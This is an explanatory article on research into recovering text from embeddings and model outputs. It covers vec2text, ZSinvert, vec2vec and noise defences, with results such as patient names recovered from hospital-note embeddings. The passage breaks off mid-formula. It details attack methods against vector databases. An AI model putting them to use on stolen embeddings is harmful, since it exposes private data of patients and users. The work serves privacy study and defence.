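# Vitaly Shmatikov's work on inverting text embeddings and language model outputs

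## What was known about embeddings and privacy before 2023

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Search tools and chatbots compare embeddings to find texts with similar meanings, and many companies send embeddings to outside services while keeping the texts themselves in-house. Two papers from Cornell University in late 2023 showed that text can be recovered from a model's numerical output. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed short passages from their embeddings, often word for word, using a method called vec2text. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recovered hidden prompts, which are text that a language model receives but the user doesn't see, from the probabilities that the model gave for the next word.

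The embedding paper is by John X. Morris, Volodymyr Kuleshov, Vitaly Shmatikov and Alexander Rush, in that order. The prompt paper is by Morris, Wenting Zhao, Justin Chiu, Shmatikov and Rush. Before these papers, Shmatikov, a computer security researcher at Cornell, had worked for years on the related problem of how machine learning systems leak the data that people feed them.

### How a vector database works

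A clinic might want its staff to search patient notes by asking questions in plain language. It could run each note through an encoder, the model that turns a text into its embedding. It could then keep the notes on its own computers and send only the embeddings to an outside company, which would store them in a vector database that can find the embeddings closest to a query. This would keep the notes private only if the company couldn't work out their contents from the embeddings.

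An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Layers of arithmetic then mix these lists, so that the numbers for "dose" reflect the words around it. Finally, the encoder usually averages the lists into a single one, the embedding, which has the same length (often 768 numbers) regardless of the text's length. People can't interpret the individual numbers, but they can compare embeddings by how close they are to each other. Developers commonly train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and the one that follows it, until these pairs have similar embeddings and random pairs don't.

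The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simplified example, an encoder that produces only two numbers gives the note "Anna Weber missed her second dose of insulin on Monday" the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a note about the car park the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). A nurse asks "Which patients skipped their medication?", which the encoder turns into (0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the dot product. It is 0.96 between the question and the first note, even though they have no words in common, and 0.28 between the question and the second. The database returns the index number of the first note, and the clinic's own computer fetches the text.

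Vector databases spread quickly once companies began connecting language models to their own documents. In *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 article in The Gradient, Morris describes an engineer who builds such a system and sees the database fill with rows of random-seeming numbers, while the customer documents apparently never leave the premises. Morris then asks what would happen if a hacker copied the rows, or if the database company wanted to sell their contents to advertisers.

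### What counts as recovering a text

To recover text from its embedding, an attacker would need to perform inversion, which means working out a model's input from its output. How hard this is depends partly on the attacker's access to the encoder. An attacker with white-box access has the encoder's weights and can calculate how a small change in the input would move the embedding. With black-box access, the attacker can only send texts to the encoder and see the resulting embeddings. Black-box access is realistic because many developers rely on the same few encoders, which anyone can query. An attacker can embed millions of texts from the web and collect as many pairs of text and embedding as the budget allows.

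Researchers score a reconstruction in several ways, and the scores can differ sharply. Suppose an attacker turns the embedding of the clinic's note into "Anna Weber missed her first dose of insulin on Monday", with one of the ten words wrong. This is a failure under exact match, the share of texts recovered without error. Token F1 runs from 0 to 100 and ignores word order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the original) and recall (the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction). If each word is one token, both are nine tenths, so the score is 90.

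BLEU, also scored from 0 to 100, measures how many of the reconstruction's runs of one to four words also appear in the original. Here 9 of 10 single words match, as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four. The geometric mean of those fractions gives a BLEU of 66. BLEU also penalizes reconstructions that are shorter than the original. If the attacker had produced the ten correct words in reverse order, token F1 would be 100 and BLEU would be 0. Exact match can understate a leak, since the reconstruction above fails it but still reveals the patient's name and illness.

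### Why exact recovery looked unlikely

Encoders lose information. Many neural networks contain a step that replaces every negative number with zero, as The Gradient points out, and the original number can't be recovered from that zero. The final averaging discards more. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, concluded from the averaging that an encoder is not one-to-one, so no attacker can build a perfect inverse. This doesn't rule out recovering ordinary sentences, because an encoder could give some strings of gibberish the same embedding and still give every ordinary sentence a different one. Training gave another reason to doubt that text could be recovered exactly, since it rewards an encoder for placing related texts close together and does not directly reward it for preserving the difference between "first dose" and "second dose".

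In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) ruled out recovering a text by brute-force search. An attacker with black-box access could in principle embed every possible text and look for a match, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10^143 possible texts of 32 tokens, roughly the length of one long sentence.

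An embedding can be large enough to store a short text word for word. An embedding of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, occupies 24,576 bits. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes fewer than 500 bits, so the embedding could hold the text about fifty times over. The open question was whether a trained encoder preserved the wording.

Researchers in computer vision had already studied a version of this question. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for images whose internal representation in a network matched a given one, and noted that more than one image usually matches. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the image directly from the representation. They tested it on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.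 Even from the class probabilities alone, the second network could rebuild the colours and rough contours of the photograph, although classification does not obviously require keeping either.

Image inversion was only a partial precedent for text. A network trained the way Dosovitskiy and Brox trained theirs learns to output the average of all the images that could have produced its input. The output is blurry where those images differ, but a blurred photograph is still informative. Sentences can't be averaged this way, so a reconstruction needs a specific word at every position.

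### Attacks on text embeddings, 2020 to 2023

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the set of words in a sentence, without their order, and left recovering exact sequences as an open problem. For their black-box attack, they embedded 200,000 sentences from a collection of books and trained a network to predict the words behind each embedding one at a time, taking into account the words it had already predicted. They tested it on the embeddings of 100,000 other sentences from the same collection, and token F1 ranged from 55 to 74 across four encoders. When they trained the attack on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead, F1 fell by two to five points. This result matters because a real attacker will seldom have text from the same source as the victim's.

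Against BERT, a widely used language model, attacks that used the encoder's weights did worse than the black-box attack, which reached a token F1 of 60. A direct search for words whose embedding matched the target scored below 1. Adding a learned step that first mapped the embedding back to an earlier layer of the model raised the score to 50. Song and Raghunathan concluded that nobody should treat the embeddings of sensitive text as simply "vectors of real numbers".

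However, token F1 makes this kind of attack look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, rebuilt the word-set attacks, ran them on five newer encoders and found that most of the recovered words were stop words such as "I", "the" and "to". The attacks recovered fewer than 3% of named entities, the people, places and organisations that a privacy breach would usually concern. Even a complete set of words can leave the meaning unclear, since "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" contain the same three words.

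Their own attack generated whole sentences. They took GPT-2, a language model that writes text one token at a time, and put the embedding where the model expects its first token, adding a layer to adjust the embedding's size where necessary. Then they trained the model to write out the original sentence. On a dataset of casual conversation, the attack recovered around 40% of named entities, and its sentences usually kept the sense of the original. For example, given a remark by an environmental activist who loved plants and hiking, it produced a sentence about loving plants or nature from each of the five encoders' embeddings. On questions and sentences drawn from Wikipedia, it recovered about 15% of named entities. In one case it reproduced a question about a city's population in 2010 but missed the city's name, Fresno, in seven of ten attempts.

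Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, still distinguish token-level inversion, which retrieves single tokens, from sentence-level inversion, which tries to rebuild the ordered text. By the stricter measures, neither earlier attack had come close to rebuilding the text. For the vec2text paper, Morris and colleagues re-ran both on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, using an encoder built for document search. The word-set attack scored a token F1 of 51 and a BLEU of 0.3, and the GPT-2 attack scored 47 and 1.0. Neither recovered any passage exactly. These results understate what the GPT-2 attack could do on easy material, because a rival team ran it on longer and more factual text than the chat remarks of about twelve words on which it had done best. Even on those remarks, however, Li and colleagues had reported a comparable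 BLEU of only 16 to 23.

### Shmatikov's earlier research

Three of Shmatikov's earlier papers are relevant to inverting embeddings. Two show how models leak their training data, and one shows how to make models wrongly rate unrelated texts as similar. Shmatikov is the last author on all three, and Congzheng Song, who led the 2020 attack on embeddings, is a co-author of each.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether someone with black-box access to a classifier can tell that a particular record was in its training data. They built "shadow" models, which imitated the target and had known training data, and used them to train an attack model to recognize how a classifier's output differs between records it was trained on and new records. On retail purchase records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against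 models made with Google's service and 74% against models made with Amazon's. On Texas hospital records, where membership is itself sensitive, accuracy exceeded 70%. The evidence of membership came entirely from the probabilities that the classifier returned to any customer who queried it. The team distinguished this problem from inversion, which concerns the input to a model at the moment of use and is the subject of the two 2023 papers.

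In collaborative learning, an arrangement similar to the clinic's, several parties train a model together, and each keeps its data at home and shares only the resulting updates to the model. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that the updates can expose the data. A model that reads text begins with a table holding one row of numbers per word, and a round of training changes only the rows for words that occurred in that round's texts. Anyone who sees which rows changed can list the words. The team used such lists to test whether a given review of a health-care provider was among the training texts. With 32 reviews per round, the attack found every review that was in the training texts, and 92% of those it flagged were correct. With 512 per round, that share fell to 62%. Morris and colleagues observe that an embedding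 is harder to attack because it is one short list of numbers, whereas an update covers the whole model in fine detail.

The third paper seemed to count against exact inversion. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) searched for collisions, which are unrelated texts that a model scores as similar. Using white-box access to the model, their program started from a mixture of possible words at each position, adjusted the mixture to raise the similarity score, settled on actual words, and repeated these steps until the score stopped rising. In one test, a model had to pick the best reply in a conversation. When one person mentioned having gone to school to be a vet, the model ranked a garbled advertisement for a Canadian pharmacy first. Such collisions ranked first more than 99% of the time, and versions that the team constrained to read more naturally did so about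 86% of the time.

An attacker trying to invert a stolen embedding can check a guessed text by embedding it and comparing the two embeddings. For an encoder φ and a stolen embedding e, the attacker wants the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e). The check can't identify the patient note if a pharmacy advertisement can score just as high. If the note and the advertisement have identical embeddings, no method can tell which text was the source, and The Gradient calls the problem "hopeless" in that case.

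The collision experiments fell well short of showing this. In most of the tasks, the model took both texts together and returned a score, so there were no separate embeddings to compare. The reply test did compare embeddings, but it used the plain dot product, which can be higher because an embedding has a larger magnitude as well as because it points in a similar direction. A colliding text also only had to score higher than the genuine reply, whose embedding already differs from that of the remark it answers. Song and colleagues found the colliding texts by searching for them with full knowledge of the model, and did not measure how often two sentences written by people share an embedding.

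## How vec2text recovered text from embeddings in 2023, and how the result has held up

Morris and colleagues assumed that two ordinary texts almost never have the same embedding. If that is right, an attacker who finds a text whose embedding exactly matches the stolen embedding e has found the original. Inversion then becomes a search for the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e), where φ is the encoder. With only black-box access to φ, the attacker can score any guess but can't calculate which change of wording would raise the score. Vec2text trains a model to propose those changes.

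### From a first guess to an exact copy

The attack needs many texts paired with their embeddings. For GTR-base, an openly available encoder built for document search, the team used five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial encoder, they used web passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset. Embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each with OpenAI's service cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

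The team first trained an inverter, a model that generates a text from its embedding alone. They built it from T5-base, a language model that turns one text into another. T5 expects a sequence of vectors, one per token, so they added a small network that expands the single embedding into 16 vectors to use as input. The inverter reached a BLEU of 32 on Wikipedia passages and recovered none of them exactly. However, the embeddings of its guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target embeddings, and the remaining difference held information about the errors in the guesses.

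A second model, the corrector, learns to use that clue. It takes as input the target embedding, the embedding of the current guess, the difference between the two, and the tokens of the guess. The team trained it on the inverter's guesses, each paired with the correct text. Each training example involves a single correction, but during an attack, the attacker can embed the corrector's output and feed it back in as the next guess, repeating this up to 50 times.

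The paper illustrates the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German artist. The inverter produced the text for round 1, which already had the name right, and the corrector produced the text for the later rounds.

| | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | |
| Round 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
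| Round 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Round 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Round 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first correction fixed the year and the occupation, the second fixed the day and the town, and the third restored a comma. Rounds 2 and 3 have the same similarity to two decimal places, although round 2 has the wrong birthday and town. Recovering the last details therefore depends on very small differences between embeddings.

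A single chain of corrections can get stuck on a wrong text, so the team added beam search over whole texts, which keeps several guesses at once. With a beam width of b, the corrector proposes b rewrites of each of b guesses, and the attacker embeds the results and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target. At a width of eight, the largest the team tried, this takes up to 64 queries per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds.

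### The 2023 results

The best-known result, an exact match for 92% of texts, comes from the most favourable of three settings. All the scores below are for texts from the same source as the training data.

| Encoder and texts | Exact match, 50 rounds | Exact match, 50 rounds with beam search | BLEU with beam search | Token F1 with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 40.6% | 92.0% | 97.3 | 99 |
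| ada-002, web passages, up to 32 tokens | 14.8% | 60.9% | 83.4 | 96 |
| ada-002, web passages averaging 81 tokens | 3.4% | 8.0% | 55.0 | 84 |

Beam search more than doubled exact match in every row. Morris and colleagues report 52.0% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same GTR-base setting, which makes the 40.6% figure less certain.

That 52.0% comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The team trained a second corrector that never received the embedding of its own guess, and after 50 rounds it got 4.2% of passages exactly right. When the team skipped correction and instead had the inverter produce many guesses, keeping the one with the closest embedding, exact match was 1%. After 20 rounds, the corrector got about half the passages exactly right whether it began with the inverter's guess, random tokens or the word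 "the" repeated 32 times. The details of the wording must therefore have come from the target embedding, not from a lucky first guess.

The team also checked the assumption about collisions and found that very few of 1,000 reconstructions had an embedding close to the target but wording far from the original. This is good evidence that collisions rarely cause the attack to recover the wrong text, but it doesn't rule them out. The team acknowledges that the model may have learned to avoid producing colliding texts, such as those Song and colleagues built deliberately in 2020.

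The team tested the attack on sensitive material from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Its publishers had removed the patients' names, so the team used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. The attack recovered 89% of full names, compared with 11% for the inverter alone, and reproduced 26% of the notes exactly. Some of the misses were close, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". The attack recovered specific medical terms such as "hypoxic" less reliably than general words such as "arrived".

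The result is striking because the attack model was trained on Wikipedia, not hospital notes. But a name makes up a large share of a 32-token note, and the experiment doesn't show how often the attack could recover names from embeddings of full-length notes.

### Adding noise

A database owner could try to block the attack by adding a small random number to each number in an embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues tested this defense on GTR-base with ten rounds of correction. The noise level λ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

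| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At 0.01, the attack nearly fails and search barely suffers. At 0.1, search stops working as well. (The paper's main text says that search survives a noise level of 0.1, but its own table shows that this is a slip for 0.001.)

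Geometry helps explain why a noise level of 0.01 works. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, calculate that this much noise moves an embedding of 768 numbers by a distance of about 0.28. If the embedding has length 1, its cosine similarity to the clean version falls to about 0.96. A search engine can usually tolerate that, since it only has to separate relevant from irrelevant documents. But recovering the birthday and the town in the Nabo Gass example depended on differences in similarity between 0.99 and 1.00, and with this much noise even the correct text would score only about 0.96.

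The attack in this test had been trained only on clean embeddings, and the team cautioned that training on noisy ones might improve it. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) tried this with another encoder in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*. BLEU on noisy embeddings rose from 12.7 to 21.0, but exact match was still only 0.7%. Noise therefore still protects against vec2text when the attack is trained on noisy embeddings, but not against some later attacks designed to withstand it, including one from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025).

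### Attempts to reproduce the results

Zhuang and colleagues retrained vec2text from the published code and found two mistakes in the original experiment. Just over half of the Wikipedia passages in the evaluation set also appeared in the training set, and the code left out the last layer of GTR-base. The headline result does not depend on either mistake. With the duplicates removed, the original team's model still recovered 92.2% of passages exactly. A new model, trained on the correct embeddings for half as long, recovered 90.1%.

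They also trained a separate attack on each of seven other encoders, again with 32-token passages and beam search, and exact match ranged from 12% to 64%. GTR-base therefore appears to be an unusually easy target, and 92% is not typical of encoders in general. One cause of the variation was how an encoder combines its token vectors. Some encoders average them, as GTR-base does, while others use only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. In one pair of encoders trained for search, averaging raised exact match from 50% to 58% without improving search results. The highest scores came from an encoder whose training had included rebuilding text from its own embedding.

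Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, ran the original team's released models instead of training their own, so they tested the reported scores but not the training procedure. They got 94.0% exact match for GTR-base at 32 tokens and 8.1% for ada-002 on passages averaging 81 tokens, both very close to the original scores. Without beam search, GTR-base reached 59.1%, well above the 40.6% in the 2023 table.

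Seputis and Langerak couldn't check the 60.9% result for ada-002, because the vec2text team hadn't released the model trained on texts of up to 32 tokens. When they ran the 128-token model on passages cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 4.8% of them exactly. They conclude that the attack is sensitive to text length, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the same model reached a BLEU of 95 on Quora questions, which average 16 tokens. A possible explanation is that the model had trained on complete short passages, which resemble complete questions, but had seldom seen short texts that stop mid-sentence.

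The study also tested the attack on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to represent. The ada-002 attack recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "mafia4", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, without being trained on passwords. The GTR-base attack recovered none, for reasons that remain unclear. The ada-002 result shows that an embedding can preserve a text's arbitrary strings of characters, not just its topic. Each password was embedded by itself, though, and one inside a long document would probably be harder to recover.

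Seputis and Langerak confirmed that noise at 0.01 works best as a defence and tested a simpler alternative, 8-bit quantization, a form of compression that rounds each number in the embedding to one of about 256 values. BLEU fell from 59 to 19 on a collection of written arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on Quora questions. Search quality changed by no more than 0.005 on any of the five datasets. As with noise, the attack model had not been trained on the altered embeddings, and Seputis and Langerak warn that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train on them.

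### Newer commercial encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on text-embedding-3-small, one of OpenAI's newer encoders, and on Mistral's mistral-embed and GTR-base. They tested each attack on 800 texts in each of five categories. The table gives the exact-match rate, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Texts of 60 to 80 characters | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
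|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The 9.0% for GTR-base on Wikipedia is not directly comparable with the 92% from 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes ran at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. In the 2023 experiment, exact match without beam search was zero after one round and 40% after 20, so a low score after five is unsurprising. The 2023 attack on GTR-base was also trained on its 32-token Wikipedia passages 100 times over, whereas this one was trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens only twice over. Elaasar and Lopes say that their study is not a matched replication, but it does show that vec2text can recover some short texts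 exactly from a newer commercial encoder, even with a small search budget.

It is harder to tell how much of the wording came from the embeddings. The researchers selected the health-related prompts by keywords such as "symptom" and "treatment", and many may follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...". If an embedding revealed only the disease, the language model could fill in the rest from the usual phrasing of such questions. To check this, the researchers could have given the attack an embedding from a different text, or none at all, and measured how far the scores fell. They could also have counted how often the most similar prompt in a public collection was identical to the original. The study includes neither comparison, nor a score for the inverter without the corrector.

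Someone whose question has leaked has little reason to care whether the attacker read the wording from the embedding or guessed part of it. The distinction matters for predicting how well the attack would work on less formulaic text, such as a doctor's notes. The study didn't measure the recovery of names or numbers, and its ranking of the three encoders is tentative because it trained each attack only once.

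### How much the "almost" covers

The title *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* fairly describes what vec2text can do with a sentence, but it overstates what the method can do with a page. Morris and colleagues also tested the ada-002 attack on a range of search datasets, and Seputis and Langerak repeated part of that test. In both studies, scores fell steeply as texts got longer.

| Dataset | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 | Token F1, 2023 | Token F1, 2025 |
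|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Biomedical articles | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The rows differ in content as well as length. The attack had trained on MS MARCO, and the biomedical and news articles are less like that training data. The 2025 scores are also lower than the original ones for several datasets, possibly because the original team used other versions of the model and samples of as few as 90 texts, but both studies show the same overall pattern. At around 80 tokens, a reconstruction usually contains an error but has most of the right words. At 128 tokens, it has roughly a third to a half of them, and few are in the right order.

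Morris and colleagues did not test anything longer, although they note that popular encoders accept thousands of tokens and that people routinely embed long texts. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran vec2text on summaries of clinical trials averaging 304 tokens. They embedded each reconstruction and its original with a separate encoder, and the average cosine similarity was 0.70. It rose to 0.77 after they trained the attack further on such summaries, and it was 0.82 when they embedded each section of a summary separately and joined the reconstructions. They didn't report exact match, so these scores show that much of the subject matter was recovered, but not how much of the wording was. The improvement from splitting the summaries means that a database that stores a long document as many short pieces is easier to attack than one that stores a single embedding for the whole.

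An embedding has a fixed size, so, as The Gradient points out, it can't store a text of unlimited length. But even an embedding of 768 numbers could hold a 128-token text more than ten times over, so storage space alone doesn't explain the failures at that length. Either encoders discard more of the wording as texts get longer, or the wording is still there and vec2text can't extract it. In the second case, a better attack could recover longer texts from embeddings that companies have already stored.

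## Attacks on vector databases that need less access, and the defences

Vec2text needs about five million embedded texts and a separately trained attack for each encoder. Training took Elaasar and Lopes 32 to 62 hours per encoder on five graphics processors. The attacker must also be able to query the encoder throughout, so the attack can't begin if the victim's encoder is unknown.

In 2025, Shmatikov and colleagues at Cornell published two attacks that have fewer requirements than vec2text. ZSinvert doesn't have to be trained for each encoder, and vec2vec works without access to the encoder. Both recover far less of the exact wording than vec2text does.

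### ZSinvert

ZSinvert, by Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, builds a text one token at a time. The attacker prompts an ordinary language model with "tell me a story" and maintains 30 partial texts. At each step, the model proposes the 30 most likely next tokens for each one. The attacker uses the encoder to embed all 900 extended texts and keeps the 30 with the highest cosine similarity to the stolen embedding. The language model keeps the candidates fairly close to normal English, while the similarity scores steer them towards the meaning of the stolen text.

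The result tends to have the right subject but the wrong words, so the attacker repeats the search with the prompt "write a sentence similar to" followed by the first result. A correction model then takes the attempts so far as input and predicts the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained this model once, in ten minutes, on attempts to reconstruct 400 web passages from the embeddings of an encoder called Contriever. An attacker can reuse the model for any encoder because it works only with text. The attacker then starts another paraphrase search from the model's prediction. Nine rounds take about 90 seconds per text on one graphics processor, so a database of 10,000 short notes would take about ten days.

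The team says that ZSinvert needs far fewer queries than vec2text. With the reported settings, this holds for a single embedding but not for a large database. Each round writes 32 tokens and takes about 28,000 queries, so nine rounds take about 250,000. After inverting roughly 20 texts, the attacker has made as many queries as vec2text needs for all its training data.

The team tested ZSinvert on 32-token web passages from MS MARCO and on the first 32 tokens of emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. They did not use the correction model on the emails.

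| Encoder | Token F1, web passages, search only | Token F1 after correction | Token F1 after correction, noise of 0.01 | Token F1, emails | Emails judged to leak information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 31.8 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 30.0 | 88% |
| GTE | 38.1 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 34.8 | 82% |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0 | 50.4 | 54.3 | 21.6 | 92% |
| Contriever | 59.0 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 63.9 | 86% |

Reconstructions with a token F1 of 50 to 60 fall far below the 99 that vec2text reached on short Wikipedia passages, but they can still expose the important facts. For a passage about the cost of removing a 45-foot tree, around $450, the reconstruction contained both numbers in a differently worded sentence.

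The leakage figures in the last column come from a much looser test than exact match. The team showed GPT-4 the original email and the reconstruction and asked, "Does the reconstructed email leak any information about the original email?", allowing only yes or no as an answer. Some leaks were substantial. From an email congratulating someone on a promotion to MD, ZSinvert produced a garbled text that still mentioned the congratulations, the promotion and the title. But a reconstruction that revealed only that the email was friendly could also count as a leak. GTE-Qwen has the highest leakage and the lowest token F1, which shows how weakly the two scores are related. The team doesn't report how often GPT-4 answered yes when given a reconstruction of an unrelated email, so it is unclear how far above chance these percentages are.

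Noise of 0.01 nearly defeats vec2text but made almost no difference to ZSinvert, probably because it mainly hides exact details that ZSinvert rarely gets right. Noise of 0.1 reduced ZSinvert's token F1 to between 30 and 38, but it also ruins search.

A later test by Wang and colleagues casts some doubt on these scores. They ran ZSinvert on embeddings with noise of 0.01 and got a token F1 of only 15 for GTR-base and 12 for a version of GTE. The reconstructions had embeddings about as close to their targets as in the original study, so the search seems to have worked, but few of the words matched. The two groups used different test texts, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

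### vec2vec and unknown encoders

ZSinvert still requires the attacker to know the encoder and query it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered a thief who has copied a vector database but can't access the encoder and knows only the language of the texts. The thief can't check a guess by embedding it with another encoder, because different encoders usually give the same text unrelated numbers.

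Their method, vec2vec, translates the stolen embeddings into those of an encoder the thief has. It relies on the conjecture that encoders arrange texts in similar ways even when the numbers differ. For example, the clinic's note about a missed insulin dose should be close to other notes about diabetes and far from the note about the car park, whichever encoder the clinic uses.

One network converts the stolen embeddings into a shared latent space, a set of coordinates in which a text should have the same position whichever encoder was used. Another network converts the thief's own embeddings into the same space, and further networks convert positions in it back into either kind of embedding. The thief has no text embedded by both encoders, so the training can't use examples of correct translations and has to rely on general properties that correct translations would have.

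An adversarial loss trains the translator to produce embeddings that, as a group, resemble real ones. A network called a discriminator learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable to the discriminator. The method also uses adversarial training in the latent space. This isn't enough by itself, because the translated embeddings could pass as real even if the translator turned the embedding of every medical note into a plausible embedding of a sports report.

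The other losses limit that freedom. If F translates from the unknown encoder to the known one and G translates back, cycle consistency penalizes the squared distance ‖G(F(x)) − x‖², so that a round trip returns each embedding x to where it started. A similar loss covers the trip into the latent space and back. The last loss preserves pairwise relationships, so texts that are close together before translation stay close afterwards. For one pair of encoders, removing either cycle consistency or the pairwise loss reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

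The team trained each vec2vec translator on a million text embeddings from each of two encoders. The texts, which were different for each encoder, came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then translated the embedding of a new text and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same text. Across 20 pairings of five encoders, this was true for 82% to 100% of texts. The range was the same for the 14 pairings in which matching without translation almost never worked. In the other six, the encoders were so alike that the untranslated embeddings matched at least 99% of the time.

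The same translators did much worse on medical records, matching between 1% and 60% of them in those 14 pairings. The team then tried to identify diseases by comparing each translated embedding with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. The ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with at least 76% when the team used the right encoder throughout.

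The team ran ZSinvert on the translated embeddings of 50 Enron emails to recover their text. GPT-4o, asked the same yes-or-no question as before, found leaked information in up to 80% of the emails for some pairs of encoders. This is the best result from a small sample, again without a check on how often GPT-4o answers yes by chance. Even on Wikipedia text, the translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.74 to 0.92 to the real ones. That is probably too inexact to recover text word for word, which depends on much smaller differences.

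Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs succeeded, and the team reports the best of several runs for each pair. A real thief would find it harder to pick the best run, because measuring the share of correct matches requires texts embedded by both encoders. Database size also matters. One translator matched 81% of texts when trained with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, but 1% with 10,000.

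These tests also differ from a real theft in their training data. The team trained the translators on two samples of the same kind of text, and only afterwards tested them on medical records. A thief with a stolen hospital database would have to train on the medical embeddings, alongside whatever texts were available. The experiments don't show how well vec2vec works when the two training samples cover different subjects.

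*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) needs far less computation than vec2vec and is much more stable. It groups each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the two encoders by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others from its own encoder. It repeats this 30 times, uses the matched clusters as landmarks to pair up embeddings approximately, and finds the rotation that best fits the pairs. It then refines the rotation with further rounds of pairing and fitting. A run takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec.

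With about 26,000 embeddings from each encoder, mini-vec2vec matched 96% to 100% of texts in all 20 pairings, and repeated runs gave nearly identical results. The rare failures still matched about 90% of texts correctly. But both samples again came from Natural Questions, and Dar measured only matching and did not test medical records or recover any text. The result makes it unwise to rely on keeping the encoder secret, but it doesn't show that a thief could read the documents.

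### Noise against a denoising attack

Adding noise to embeddings is the least disruptive defence, since at a level of 0.01 it barely affects search. Wang and colleagues tested it against an attacker who can query the encoder but receives only noisy embeddings, and who tries to remove the noise. This setup makes vec2text's corrections especially unreliable, because the target and the embedding of each guess contain separate noise. The combined noise is typically about 40% larger than the noise in one embedding.

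The attacker first trains a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean embedding from a noisy one. Normally this would require clean examples to learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided the need for them with a statistical result known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a noisy embedding y of d numbers and a noise level σ, the denoiser h learns to minimize

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

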